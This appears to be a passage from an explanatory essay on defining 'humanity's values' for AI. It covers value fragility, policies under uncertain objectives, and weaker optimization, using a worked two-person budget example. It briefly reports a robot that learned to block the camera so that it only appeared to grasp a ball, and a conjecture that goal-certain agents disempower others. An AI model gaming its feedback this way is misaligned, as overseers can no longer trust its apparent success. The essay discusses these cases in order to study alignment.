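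Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that it is good to give to charity and wrong to steal from the poor. But Alexander suggests that following utilitarianism to its extreme would mean filling the universe with drugged rats, while following religion to its extreme would mean spending our time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

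Alexander's explanation is that people developed all these systems to fit the same familiar cases. If he is right, the agreement that psychologists and anthropologists find is weak evidence that people would agree about unfamiliar cases. But his extremes are caricatures, because each takes one principle and drops everything else its supporters care about. Few religious believers, for example, want only to sing hymns. Someone with many values, each with diminishing returns, would choose a more varied future than any of these.

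Carlsmith then extends the argument to a conclusion he doesn't believe, that the only safe ruler of the universe would be you, at this moment. If small differences in values ruin everything, you can't trust even your own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith expects that many people would create futures he would consider far better than paperclips, and he thinks several of the argument's assumptions are open to question.

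### Is value really that fragile?

The first step is the weakest. Its extreme version is that, once the search is wide enough, the best outcome according to slightly wrong values is no better, according to the right values, than a random one. But Amir's best outcome is still better than that by Cora's values, because he wants basic goods too and so includes one unit of them. A random arrangement of matter would probably contain no food, medicine or people. What both people value survives optimization, but only in the amount that the person in charge wants. Carlsmith agrees that we need a much fuller account of when and why the connection between two sets of values breaks down.

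In a footnote he reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. Human faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but systems trained to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Whether value is fragile in practice therefore depends on which errors people and machines actually make, not just on which errors would be fatal.

A small target isn't always hard to hit. The essay for Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are everywhere because engineers designed them to fly. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a good future to be unlikely just because few possible futures are good. It is less helpful when the target is indefinite, because engineers knew what counted as flying, whereas Amir and Cora would each aim at a different outcome.

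Much of the problem would disappear if people's values levelled off. However, Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that people's selfish wishes would at some point be satisfied, leaving the remaining resources to more impartial ones. He also asks why, if levelling off is the answer, developers couldn't build AI systems whose values level off too. Even one value that never levels off is enough to bring the problem back. For example, a person content with ten units of art might still want ever more descendants.

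A commenter on the essay argues that powerful beings with different values are not always bad for us. Population growth adds people whose values differ from ours and reduces our share of power, yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The commenter accepts that AI systems could be a threat if they were warlike or united against humans.

This objection works against a general fear of other people's values, but Carlsmith's argument is about someone with unlimited power. Other people are usually good to live among because they trade with us and can't simply take what we have. Carlsmith makes a similar point himself, that human beings never had identical values and have lived together partly by making sure nobody could rule unchecked. Seen this way, much of the danger comes from how power is distributed. But he warns that a balance of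 power is not enough, because whatever we care about also needs enough power behind it to survive. If one AI wanted only staples and another only thumbtacks, their rivalry wouldn't help people.

### What a machine could do instead

Amir's and Cora's utilities can also stand for two admissible readings of "humanity's values". The table shows what several policies would do with 1,000 units if their favorite goods never levelled off:

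| What the machine does | Amir | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes Amir's utility | 999 | 0 |
| Buys only what both of them value | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Maximizes an average that gives Amir 51 percent of the weight | 998.7 | 0.7 |
| Picks at random from the best 1 percent of outcomes for Amir (average result) | 936 | 36 |
| Gives each of them half the budget | 499.5 | 499.5 |

**Acting only on agreement.** The most cautious policy, based on supervaluation, is to act only where all admissible readings agree. If this means buying only goods that have value under both readings, the machine spends everything on food and medicine. This favors neither side, but each person gets less than 2 percent of what they would get under the even compromise.

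The policy does better if the machine compares whole outcomes. Both readings rank the even compromise above a world with only basic goods, so the machine may move from that world to the compromise. But both also rank a world with one unit of basic goods, 990 of art and nine of cathedrals above the basic-goods world, and this gives Amir 990 and Cora nine. Requiring the readings to agree therefore prevents the machine from wasting the budget but doesn't determine how to divide it.

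The computer scientist Peter Eckersley instead proposes keeping the objective uncertain. His paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) starts from Arrhenius's proof that every complete ranking of populations must accept at least one of six unattractive conclusions. One is that, however happy a population is, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius proves this by finding principles that each look compelling but together rank populations in a cycle, as majority voting can do with options.

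Eckersley therefore recommends that machines making high-stakes decisions not rely on a complete, certain ranking. They could leave some comparisons open. He proves that in any such cycle they must leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. The machines could instead give each comparison a probability. Every orderly ranking breaks at least one link in a cycle of *n* links, so the chances of breaking each link add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/*n* or higher. In the majority cycle between Large, Steady and Dwindle, at least one majority would have a one-in-three or higher chance of being overruled by the machine.

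A machine that can't rank its options still has to do something. Eckersley suggests that it could wait, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to break the tie, though he admits that none of these is ideal. The developers' choice of method matters a great deal. A machine that maximizes the average score can go to an extreme even when it is unsure about the goal. If it gives Amir's reading a probability of 51 percent, it buys no cathedrals. At exactly 50 percent, every way of dividing the remaining 998 units between art and cathedrals gets the same average score.

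A rule that requires a clear lead before acting would do better, since the machine would stop and ask people when the lead is only 51 to 49. Asking helps if people have information the machine lacks. But if the phrase is indefinite, nobody has a fact that would settle its meaning, and whoever answers is making a decision for Amir and Cora. The 51 percent is then a weight that somebody chose, not really a probability that Amir's reading is correct.

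Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. He compares this to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty. His second conjecture is that agents with uncertain goals won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of goals. This is harder to believe, because a machine unsure whether to make art or build cathedrals could use other people's resources for either.

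**Optimizing less hard.** A machine might also accept a good outcome instead of searching for the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant represent selection as a threshold that excludes every option scoring below it. Suppose the machine considers every way of dividing the 1,000 units and picks at random from those above a threshold for Amir's utility. With no threshold, each person gets 339 on average. If it picks from the best 10 percent for Amir, he averages 793 and Cora averages 110. With the best 0.01 percent, he averages 994 and she averages 4.

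Weak optimization therefore protects Cora from a machine following a reading that is wrong for her, but it is a wasteful way to share. Even with no threshold, both of them do worse than under the even compromise. The policy makes most sense when nobody has thought of the reading the machine leaves out, because it protects people whose values the developers overlooked.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), a later essay by Carlsmith, argues that developers don't need to build AI systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He accepts that if an AI's goals were optimized that hard, alien motivations would be a serious problem, and even slightly flawed human motivations might be one. But he thinks safe AI can mean something less ambitious, especially at intermediate levels of capability. If so, developers could postpone much of the question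 of what "humanity's values" means, though people would still have to decide what to do with the resources that AI made available.

If Amir and Cora divide the budget into 500 units each and share the cost of one unit of basic goods, each ends up with 499.5. They lose 0.2 compared with the even compromise because neither has a reason to pay for a second unit of basic goods. Cora still does much better than she would under Amir's best outcome, and moral trade could improve the result if they valued the same resources differently. But dividing the budget only works if the goods can be divided and neither person objects to what the other buys.

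Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate reading. If Amir's view came in two versions, one that favored painting and one that favored sculpture, an equal split among readings would give art two-thirds of the budget. Near-copies of an option cause the same problem for Borda counting.

So far we have assumed that Amir and Cora each have definite utilities. Charlie Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart* drops that assumption. In the last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that even complete knowledge of a person's brain may leave room for different accounts of what the person wants. Suppose we had only seen Amir with one unit or less. His choices would fit ln(*b*), ln(*b*) + *a* and ln(*b*) + *c* equally well, and if nothing else about him favored one of these formulas, the machine would have no true formula to find.

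Steiner proposes comparing reasonable models of human values with one another instead of comparing a machine's model with a set of true values. Familiar errors still count under this approach. In one experiment, people trained a robot to pick up a ball, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it had succeeded. But a machine can also go wrong by modeling people in a way they would reject, by settling conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or by creating conditions in which it no longer makes sense to say that people have preferences. He wants the machine to learn how people want it to interpret them, and to be careful about entering situations where the models disagree.

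If Amir and Cora both wanted the machine to split the difference whenever its models conflicted, it would have a reason to choose the compromise, which none of the models supports by itself. But people may disagree about this too, and Steiner lists how to learn and apply such wishes among his unsolved problems. He also accepts that avoiding large effects could be a serious drawback if we want to change a lot.

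A commenter on his essay adds that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technology. A machine with 1,000 units can't limit itself to choices on which Amir and Cora have always agreed. Leaving 999 units unspent would be new to both, and both would prefer almost any other use of them.
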